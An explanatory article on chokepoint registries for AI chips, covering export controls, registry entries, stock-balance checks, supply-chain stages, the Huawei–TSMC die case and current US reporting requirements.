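# Chokepoint registries for AI chips and model weights

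## What is a chokepoint registry?

A chokepoint registry is a standing record of controlled goods that officials compile at the few stages nearly every unit must pass through, such as manufacture, sale, border crossing and transfer to a new owner. For the chips that train and run AI, the record would show which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Researchers proposed it because once a maker has sold an AI chip, neither the maker nor any government necessarily knows who has it.

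Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, acknowledged to a US Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had ever knowingly diverted any chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

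In a case from the previous month, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of an Nvidia-based server rack in a Shanghai firm's loan filings, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping that kind of rack to China requires a US licence. The reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned the rack's model and its manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan. When they asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack, it declined to answer, citing company policy. A registry would let an enforcement office look up the buyers.

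### AI chips, model weights and export controls

An AI chip, or accelerator chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, connected by fast links and running for weeks or months, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring such hardware. The chips are rarely shipped individually. The Shanghai rack is of a type that holds 72 of them and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

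Training produces a long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Shavit notes that people can copy weights without being detected, and Sastry and colleagues cite this ease of sharing as a reason to govern hardware instead, since chips are physical objects that people can count. Registering weights is a separate problem, and a harder one than registering chips.

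Export controls are rules that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The Biden administration imposed sweeping restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in 2022, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Performance thresholds determine which chips the restrictions cover. Chinese companies could still legally import two Nvidia models, the A800 and H800, until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Around the turn of 2026, the Trump administration loosened the rules by allowing sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two identical chips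 in the same Chinese building may therefore have different legal status, depending on when each was imported.

The controls apply when a chip is sold. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical options, that they depend on some way to verify who uses the chip afterwards but do not provide one.

### What separates a registry from its neighbours

Proposals for chokepoint registries differ in detail but share a core, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes as mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and every sale requires an update.

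A complete file of export licences would not do the same job, because many smuggled chips did not need a licence when they were first sold. Smugglers typically buy through shell companies in third countries and re-export from there, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper adds that BIS probably sees few licence applications for advanced chips, because the ban covers whole countries. The paper's draft reporting rule is therefore separate from the licensing system.

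A tag, such as a serial number, gives a unit an identity and nothing more. The Shanghai rack had a perfectly good one.

Location verification checks that a chip is where someone says it is, for instance by timing its replies to a trusted server. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location tracking for advanced processors, The Business Times reports. Tracking would help a registry a great deal but would not replace it. A reply can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who owns it, and detecting that a chip has stopped replying requires a list of the chips that should reply.

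A usage monitor records what a chip computes. An owner could be correctly registered for years while running a computation that some future treaty forbids. Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering effort but no fundamental research, and places on-chip metering of computation among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

### What an entry contains

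A useful entry has seven kinds of information.

| Field | Contents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | A serial number or stronger mark, one per unit | Distinguishes one chip from another of the same type |
| Model | Product name and export classification | Shows which rules apply and how much computing power the unit adds |
| Owner | Name, address and contact details | Gives investigators someone to ask |
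| Site | Address and operator of the building | Gives inspectors somewhere to look |
| Authorised use | Permitted users, places and purposes, with dates | Separates a lawful move from diversion |
| Transfers | Date and both parties, for every change of hands | Lets officials compare the seller's account with the buyer's |
| Retirement | Date and cause: scrapped, destroyed or lost | Keeps dead chips out of the stock |

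The 2025 draft rule from CNAS comes close to this list. It would require the serial number, the product name and classification, whether the owner has declared the item lost, the new owner, the operator of the new site, and the start and end dates of the transaction, but not what the chip is for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is written for an international agreement, would add the declared end use and the whole ownership history.

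A registry needs separate fields for owner and location because either can change without the other. Under the draft rule, moving a chip between two of a company's buildings is a change of location, and selling it is a change of ownership even if it never leaves its rack. Loans and leases do not count as changes of ownership, so a company that leases chips without moving them could have full use of them and never appear in the record.

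### The stock balance

Entries become evidence when someone adds them up and compares the result with a physical count. The sum is the one any warehouse uses:

opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements = expected stock

Suppose a data-centre operator starts the year with 8,000 chips, receives 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 100. The register should show 8,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 100 = 9,400. If inspectors count 9,250, then 150 chips, or about 1.6 percent, are unaccounted for. Ansari compares chip registries to the similar accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium.

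Inspectors cannot tell from the size of the gap what caused it. The operator may have secretly sold 150 chips, a technician may have thrown out a failed batch without telling anyone, a clerk may have booked 2,000 arrivals when 1,850 came, or the inspectors may have missed a room. Identifiers narrow this down by showing which 150 chips are absent, and therefore which delivery or hall to ask about. They also prevent the operator from hiding the gap by borrowing 150 chips from a neighbour on the day of the count, which would work if the register held only totals.

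Reported retirements are the weak point in the count. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), an earlier working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, estimated that roughly 5 percent of Nvidia A100s in heavy use fail each year, extrapolating from the chip's specification and the record of an older supercomputer. Not every failed chip is scrapped, but at that rate a fleet of 9,000 would have about 450 failures a year, so an owner who reported 150 smuggled chips as burnt out would not stand out. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate when one owner loses a large number of chips, which would address false losses reported all at once but perhaps not those spread over time.

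The same calculation works for the whole world. Whenever one owner transfers a chip, another receives it, so transfers cancel out, and the global stock should equal all the chips factories have made minus all those owners have retired. Shavit thought the production figure would be relatively easy to establish, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training.

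The opening figure is much less reliable. By 2023 makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and governments may be unable to locate many of them. Any error in the opening figure changes the result. If the operator in the example really began with 7,850 chips, none are missing. The 2025 CNAS draft does not include an opening inventory. It would cover only changes of place or owner that involve a foreign party or location and more than 100 chips in three months, so chips that neither move nor change owner would never be recorded. The resulting log of movements would be useful to investigators but too incomplete to calculate a balance.

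### Three purposes, three different records

Most of the American discussion is about smuggling. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It extrapolated from press reports of known cases, which is roughly the best anyone outside government can do without records of who bought what. To help against smuggling, a registry has to cover exported chips, name each chip's current owner and site, and preserve what the rules allowed on the date of each transfer.

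Others want governments to know who holds large amounts of computing power, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states should identify stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad before the hardware becomes too difficult to track. A register for this purpose has to include domestic chips, which an export register would leave out. It also has to link subsidiaries to their parent companies, since separate totals for each shell company would be useless. It could be less exact about individual serial numbers, and it could exempt small owners. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development happens on rented chips, so even an accurate list of owners would largely identify the companies renting chips out rather than the developers using them. Regulators would need reports from cloud companies to identify those developers.

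Treaty verification is the most demanding of the three. The party under scrutiny may be a government with ample means to hide chips, and the registry has to support the claim that no secret stockpile exists. It must therefore track chips from the factory, before they have a final owner, and cover every party to the agreement. Rival states would have to trust the same entries, which raises the question of who keeps them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an ownership and location registry as highly feasible within a year. That seems fair for building the database, but less plausible for filling it accurately, given the opening-stock problem.

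### Where the proposal came from

In March 2023, Shavit proposed an early treaty version of the registry, called a "chip-owner directory", as part of a scheme for checking that nobody was training forbidden models. Monitors would watch production at the fabrication plants and follow the chips through cutting and packaging. If any chips went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner, who would report any later resale or damage. Inspectors could then pick chips at random from the directory and examine their activity logs.

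Fist and Grunewald applied the idea to export enforcement that October. They argued that BIS "has no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be located" and proposed a pilot registry with random inspections, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. Owners would report chips that they resold, lost or destroyed. The plan did not require a treaty or cooperation from allies.

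In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues widened the idea again, to an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to an auditable ledger. They thought it unlikely that a secret plant would produce untraced "ghost chips", because advanced chips are so hard to manufacture. They worried more about privacy and about how a corrupt or oppressive government might use the information. The co-authors did not all agree on which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable.

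Two months later, in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) asked whether the United States could carry out such a policy. Cheng thought registering chips at manufacture would be easy, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and the government would deal with only two or three companies. Getting later transfers reported looked much harder. To make one foreign company report a sale to another, the United States would have to broaden its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad, and allies would probably object.

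Later proposals differ widely in scope. The 2025 CNAS draft is a lean version designed to fit BIS's existing budget and powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published a month later, calls for the United States and its allies to track each advanced chip from fabrication to data centre to destruction.

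## Where in a chip's path does registration work best?

Registration works best at a stage that meets six conditions, and no stage in an AI chip's life meets all of them.

### What makes a chokepoint reliable

Registration works best at a stage where few actors handle the chip, because an enforcement office can audit three companies every year but only a sample of three thousand. The stage should also have no practical way around it. Otherwise, buyers with something to hide would bypass it, and the register would list mostly honest buyers.

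Officials must be able to count the units, because the stock balance is calculated by subtraction. Each unit's identity should be hard to forge, because otherwise a smuggler could copy a serial number onto a dead board and show inspectors a full rack. Makers can back up a printed number with a cryptographic key inside the chip.

Whoever writes a registry entry should not gain from falsifying it. Sellers might, because a factory that classifies an order as controlled may lose the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar problem in January 2025, when it drew up lists of trusted chip designers and packagers. It excluded companies headquartered in China and certain other countries on the ground that they might come under heavy pressure to give factories false information (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

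Regulators also have to be able to collect a penalty from the violator. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to a Chinese customer through its Korean subsidiary without licences, as reported in Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). BIS could make it pay because the company has assets and future business in the United States, which a trading firm that exists for only a couple of months does not have.

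The machines were worth about $126 million, and the law caps the fine at twice the value of the transaction. That cap weakens the threat even for companies that can pay. Suppose a sale worth V brings a profit of mV, and the chance that BIS detects and fines it is p. The expected fine is at most 2pV, so it exceeds the profit only if p is greater than m/2. The fine alone would deter a seller with a 40 percent margin only if the seller thought the chance of being fined was above 20 percent. Prosecution or the loss of US suppliers would add to the deterrent, but a cautious regulator would not rely on the fine alone.

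Sastry and colleagues give four reasons computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because it can be measured in operations per second, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is also concentrated. They rate computing power high on all four properties, and training data low on detectability and concentration.

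Concentration keeps the number of actors small, excludability lets officials block detours or cut off an offender's supply, and quantifiability makes a count meaningful. Detectability matters later, when inspectors compare the register with actual buildings. Rules and engineering are still needed to keep record-keepers honest and make serial numbers hard to copy, because none of the four properties does either.

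### Following one chip

From server assembly onwards, the numbers in this table are guesses at the order of magnitude.

| Stage | Who handles the chip | Rough number | What they already record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies with their own chips | A few that matter | Specifications, orders, customers |
| Fabrication | Contract factories, chiefly TSMC | Two or three | Designer, manufacturing process, quantity |
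| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three | Product, customer, quantity |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist packagers | About two dozen outside China | Parts received, test results, rejects |
| Server assembly | Makers of boards, servers and racks | Tens | Serial numbers, components, first buyer |
| Distribution | Distributors, resellers, freight firms | Hundreds or more | Invoices, next buyer |
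| Customs | An authority on each side of the border | More than 100 | Declared goods, value, recipient |
| Installation | Data-centre operators | Hundreds or more | Inventory, position in the building, power use |
| Resale | Owners and brokers | Unknown | Private invoices |
| Scrapping | Owners, recyclers, makers that take returns | Unknown | Warranty returns, disposal certificates |

At the design stage, officials can learn what a chip should look like and how fast it should be, but there are no chips to count yet. The field is small. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in figures from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. Entering the field is expensive. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at upwards of $500 million on one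 recent generation of manufacturing technology and perhaps more than $700 million on the next. BIS's first list of approved designers nevertheless has 33 names. Some, such as Alphabet and Amazon, design AI chips for their own data centres, while others, such as Boeing, do not compete with Nvidia.

Of the stages in a chip's path, fabrication involves the fewest companies. A foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, CSIS reports. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90 percent of contract production at the most advanced sizes in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Both rely on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A buyer who wants a leading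 chip therefore has almost no other source, apart from plants outside the controlled supply chain. Ansari argues, however, that the period in which this concentration makes hardware governance workable is getting shorter. A major weakness of the foundry as a record-keeper is that it deals with the company that ordered the chip and may never learn which company will use it.

Next, a packager mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single unit. Three companies supply almost all of this memory for AI processors. Packaging is arguably the best stage at which to first register an individual chip, because the processor is now finished and tested, and its real performance can be measured. BIS compiled its initial list of 24 approved packagers by looking for firms outside China and certain other countries that already worked on advanced logic chips, so the list also gives a rough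 count of such firms.

Packaging is also scarce, which makes this stage harder to bypass for now. *IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 chip designers called packaging and testing capacity the most pressing bottleneck in the supply chain. But the designers were responding by signing up more partners, which would give a registry more companies to watch.

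Server assemblers mount the processor on a board, put the board in a server, and often put the server in a rack. They give these larger units serial numbers, mostly for warranty and repair, and know who bought them first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip covered by US rules stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. Registration at this stage could use countable units and existing records, but it would involve more companies than is ideal, and the first buyer may be a reseller.

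Distribution is the worst stage for registering chips before their first use. Distributors are numerous and easy to replace, they earn money on every sale, and a smuggler can set one up for a single order. An invoice shows only the next buyer.

Customs officers usually gain nothing from a false entry and can punish one by seizing the shipment. But they see only goods that cross a border, and they mostly rely on what the exporter declares. Ordinary tariff codes also group AI servers with other computers.

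Governments can also create a chokepoint where the supply chain lacks one. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in force since 15 January, requires independent testing in the United States for certain chip exports to China. Such chips, if made in Taiwan, must go through a US laboratory which would not otherwise handle them, and officials could ask the laboratory to log their serial numbers. This would cover only chips whose exporters apply for permission.

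Once a data-centre operator installs a chip, at least the operator knows exactly where it is. Big sites are easy to spot, and Sastry and colleagues note that a relatively small number of data centres host much of the computing for leading AI models. The chip's user can still be hard to identify. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

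Resale is weak on almost every condition. The buyer and seller may be the only people who know about the sale, and if it is illegal, both benefit from keeping quiet. Scrapping is only slightly better, and the evidence depends on how the owner disposes of the chip. The maker will have a record of a failed chip returned under warranty, but if the owner throws a chip away, the only evidence is the owner's own statement.

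### Why one checkpoint is not enough

A few upstream companies handle nearly every chip but do not know who will finally use it, while the thousands of downstream companies that collectively know the users are too many for any office to watch closely. BIS chose the upstream end for its January 2025 reporting rule because only a small number of foundries can make the controlled chips, and they can help to verify the much larger group of designers and packagers they work with. The quarterly reports cover the designer, the product and the quantity sold, but not the data centre, which may not have been chosen yet.

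A registry entry made at the factory would be accurate but, on its own, nearly useless for finding a chip three years later. An entry made at the data centre would be very useful, but only for operators who report, and it wouldn't show which operators don't. Linking the two requires both parties to record every handover, using an identifier that stays with the chip.

Suppose each processor contains two dies. A foundry reports sending 100,000 dies to a packager, and the packager reports 47,000 finished processors and 6,000 rejected dies. These reports agree, because 2 × 47,000 + 6,000 = 100,000. If the server makers then report receiving only 45,000 processors, officials know that 2,000 went missing between the packager and the server makers, and they know whom to question. They could not have found this gap from the foundry's report alone or the server makers' reports alone.

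A dishonest packager could still sell 2,000 processors secretly and report 45,000 processors and 10,000 rejects, and the totals would balance. Someone could catch this only by noticing that the reject rate had risen from 6 percent to 10 percent, or by insisting on seeing the rejects. Matching reports are also weak evidence when one person controls both companies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a similar sequence for treaties: first establish where the chips are, either by monitoring factories or through declarations that inspectors check, and then watch the chips continuously. It recommends this over searching for secret data centres because covert sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow.

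Registration at the last link, the data centre, has to continue after the chips are installed. National Law Review notes that under a BIS rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre may need a new licence if it starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, even though the chips haven't moved. Factory and customs records could not capture that change.

### A chip, a server or a rack?

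US export law already uses more than one unit, with one classification for advanced chips and another for computers that contain them. A registry's choice of unit affects how easy it is to check and which thefts it can detect. If an operator has 9,216 chips in 128 racks of 72, a register of racks needs 128 entries, and an inspector could check the labels in an afternoon. But a thief who took one chip from each of 72 racks would leave all 128 racks in place, so the count would still match. A register of chips would show 72 missing, or about 0.8 percent.

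The burden of registering every chip comes mostly from repairs. At the failure rate that Fist and Grunewald estimated, this operator would have several hundred failures a year. Technicians would fix many of them by swapping in a different chip, and each swap would change which chip belonged to which rack. If technicians fell behind on recording the swaps, inspectors would find mismatches that had nothing to do with smuggling.

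A sensible design would make the chip the basic unit and treat servers and racks as containers. The rack's entry would list its servers, and each server's entry would list its chips. A customs officer could then scan one number for a whole rack, and an inspector could open a few racks and compare the contents with the list. Server and rack makers already have these records, so they would mostly need to keep them in a form that outsiders can read.

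Dies are a poor unit for tracking individual items because they stop being separate items once they are packaged. But a foundry can report only dies, so the account above needs a conversion from dies to processors. According to National Law Review, the monthly export reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 use product names, stock codes and quantities. This is enough information to check totals, but not individual chips.

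### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC's factories are among the most concentrated chokepoints in the chip industry, but Huawei apparently still obtained millions of dies from them. The US government has put Huawei, a Chinese technology company, on a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell it products that depend on American technology. The restriction covers TSMC's plants in Taiwan because they use American equipment, as South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* explains.

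In 2024 analysts found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. According to Taipei Times (2024), the die matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it. Reuters could not establish how the die had reached Huawei, but John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a Huawei front company in a later statement (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

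Estimates of the quantity vary, partly because people count different things. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* gives a figure of around a million finished processors, each with two dies. A register that recorded "chips" without specifying whether they were dies or finished processors would have preserved this confusion.

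TSMC knew its customer's name, the manufacturing process and the number of dies. TechSpot argues that the order should have raised suspicion, since a small company with links to crypto mining was buying a complex and expensive AI part. US rules also bar TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence, so if the part was powerful enough, the order needed one whether or not Huawei was behind Sophgo.

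The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists several reasons why a foundry may struggle to tell whether a chip exceeds the legal performance limit. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even when analysis is allowed, the file may not show clearly how the chip will perform. If another company does the packaging, it can combine dies into a product that exceeds the limit after the foundry has shipped them. BIS had told foundries to be wary of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A customer who knew the warning level could also order chips with a transistor count just below it.

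The concentration of chipmaking at TSMC gave US officials a single company to regulate, but it did not help them verify what TSMC's customers told it. Huawei could still use TSMC's factories by ordering under another name. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the method as the use of shell companies and intermediary design firms. TSMC earned money from every wafer it sold to Sophgo and would have lost that business by refusing. A factory register would have listed Sophgo accurately. That entry might have led an analyst to ask what such a company was doing with 2 million AI dies, but only if someone had been assigned to review the register.

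The penalty was uncertain as well. In April 2025 Reuters' sources said that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, under a rule that allows fines of up to twice the transaction value. If $1 billion were the maximum and covered all of Heim's 3 million dies, TSMC would have charged about $170 for each. This rough calculation suggests that fines at the factory have a drawback, because they scale with the price of the bare die, which is a small part of a finished AI processor's value.

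Later stages did not stop Huawei either. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of the newer Ascend 910C and found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A teardown cannot show when or how the memory was sold, and BIS added new controls on such memory only in December 2024.

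BIS's January 2025 foundry rule requires foundries and packagers to presume that a die made on an advanced process is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted party vouches for it, such as an approved designer or an approved packager who attests to the final transistor count. The rule creates a small set of linked records, so the foundry no longer relies only on its customer's description.

The foundry rule's status soon came into question. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme of worldwide chip licences. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule had depended on those licences and had lost its force. House Select Committee on China material from August describes the rule's status as ambiguous, and says many companies were already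 acting as if the requirement still applied. In a letter, Moolenaar (2026) asked BIS to brief the committee on whether it had uncovered any diversion resulting from the ambiguity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and gives some designers' chips fewer ways to escape the presumption. Foundries now need a licence to ship a controlled advanced chip to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised its designer. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries cannot count as authorised, which excludes Israeli firms, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

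TSMC soon paused several shipments while it checked designers' compliance, including some for non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The presumption covers manufacturing processes that are about ten years old and also produce chips for phones, televisions and cars. A foundry can immediately verify which process a chip uses but usually cannot verify what the chip is for, so a rule that relies on the foundry delays many chips unrelated to AI.

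## What must sellers and owners report today?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to run a full register of AI chips. The United States probably comes closest, because sellers must report many exports to its officials. These reports mostly describe shipments, such as 100 servers of a certain model, and officials rarely learn what happens to the servers after the first buyer receives them.

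### Following a shipment abroad

Suppose an American company sells 100 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a Malaysian-owned data-centre operator in December 2026. The exporter first looks up the servers in the US control list, which gives each type of controlled good an export control classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. A few related entries cover products that belong mainly to another category. The number depends on the performance of the hardware model, so all 100 servers have the same one and it can't be used to tell them apart.

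Next, the exporter must determine whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the destination, the buyer and the use. This sale probably would not have needed one a month earlier. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in all five. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The rule also covers re-exports from a third country and transfers within any of the five.

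Officials decide each application individually. According to National Law Review, they consider how well the country controls its own exports and how much it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The exporter's application names the buyer and the end user and gives the model, quantity and value. An approval for 100 servers therefore covers any 100 servers of that model.

If the Malaysian data centre belonged to a company headquartered in the United States, the exporter could file a monthly report instead of getting a licence. The report must list the product and quantity, the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the final destination and any additional end users. The exporter files it, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, so the data centre has nothing to report. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so the first deadline was 1 December.

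For some sales the exporter also needs a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the goods and for what. The exporter or its freight agent then files the shipment in the Automated Export System, a federal database, giving the recipient, value, quantity, classification and any licence number. BIS estimates in the paperwork section of its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that each electronic filing takes three minutes. The exporter does not have to enter chip serial numbers, which would take longer than that for a shipment of 800 chips.

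The exporter must keep its own records of the sale for five years. The serial numbers are usually in these private files. BIS can demand the files, but an investigator who finds a server in Shanghai first has to work out whose files to ask for. BIS officers can also visit the buyer after delivery (a post-shipment verification), but they would need the seller's list to know whether they were looking at the right servers.

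| Record | Who makes it | Who receives it | Serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Exporter | Usually nobody outside the company | No |
| Licence application | Exporter | BIS | Not normally |
| End-user statement | Buyer | Exporter, sometimes BIS | Not normally |
| Customs filing | Exporter or freight agent | US government | No |
| Monthly report on sales to US-owned buyers in the five countries | Exporter | BIS | Not required |
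| Report on high-performance computers | Exporter | BIS | Yes |
| Invoices, packing lists, warranty files | Seller | Nobody, unless BIS asks | Often |

BIS already collects serial numbers under an older rule, *High performance computers*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. A company that exports a powerful enough computer to certain countries must send BIS the model and serial numbers, the licence number, and the end user's name, address and telephone number by the end of the following month. China is evidently one of those countries, since exporters must also give the number of a Chinese end-user certificate. The rule dates back to at least 2006, so there is precedent for requiring exporters to report serial numbers.

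It is a poor fit for AI servers, though, because the performance threshold measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. AI work mostly uses lower precision, so a server designed for AI may fall below the threshold. Exporters also have to send the reports by courier to a room in the Commerce Department, so somebody would presumably have to scan or type in the numbers before anyone could search them.

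Reporting usually stops at delivery. If the Malaysian operator sells 20 of its servers to another local company, it needs a licence for the transfer. Applying for one would create a new record, but a smuggler would not apply, and BIS has no running list of holdings that would show the 20 servers missing. Moving servers to another building in the same country, with the same user, does not normally count as a transfer under US export law, so a recorded address can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. The operator also has no general duty to report scrapping a server.

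The record of a sale to a buyer in Germany would contain even less. The destination-based licence requirement covers the five newly listed countries, the United Arab Emirates and three groups of countries that US officials consider risky, as A&O Shearman explains. Most sales to close allies need neither a licence nor a monthly report, so BIS has little more than the customs filing.

A few buyers report more because of special deals. US agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, made in May 2025, include strict security and reporting requirements for selected end users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

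### Sales to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere

BIS demands the most information about sales to China itself. Until January 2026 it presumed it would refuse a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the January rule, it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" under 21,000. This score combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles, and an H200 scores about 16,000. Only exports from the United States qualify, and BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to re-export such chips to China from other countries.

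The exporter must tell BIS how many units of the model it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. Its total shipments of that model to China and Macau cannot exceed half that number. This reporting gives BIS a count of chips inside the United States, which export records normally lack. But the count is only a total for each model, and it comes from a company that could sell more chips to China by overstating it. BIS plans to check exporters' certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

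The exporter must also show that the Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use up factory capacity that American customers need, and confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use.

The Chinese recipient must have procedures for checking its customers and keeping out unauthorised remote users. The exporter sends BIS a description of these procedures and of the site's physical security. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, BIS also gets a list of intended remote users based in, or with parent companies in, China or any of seven other places. This list is closer to a record of who uses the chips than anything BIS gets for most other sales, but it shows only what was planned at the time of application. A recipient that rents out chips must also agree not to pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

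The independent US laboratory that tests each shipment may check only a sample, so officials would have to add a requirement if they wanted it to log every serial number.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely. The rule may now be producing hardly any new records, because Nvidia has told investors that it has stopped selling licensed H200s (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

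A Chinese company can also try to buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is located. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under US arms restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. For the most powerful chips, BIS moved this requirement in January 2025 into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.

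Companies then asked whether the older requirement still applied to these chips. BIS answered yes in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. Until further notice, data-centre operators acting in good faith could still use, service and dispose of the chips they already had.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it was unclear how many chips exporters had sent abroad during the year the administration "left the door open". If a register had recorded each owner's ultimate parent, officials could have looked up the number.

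In November BIS stated that the rule had always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese-owned company, including cases where such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had broken the rule by reading it more narrowly. An exporter that had recorded only the buyer's name and address might not be able to tell whether it had broken the rule.

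### The office that collects the records

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025, less than Applied Materials agreed to pay in its export case. BIS has a staff of several hundred to handle licensing and enforcement for chips, machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods.

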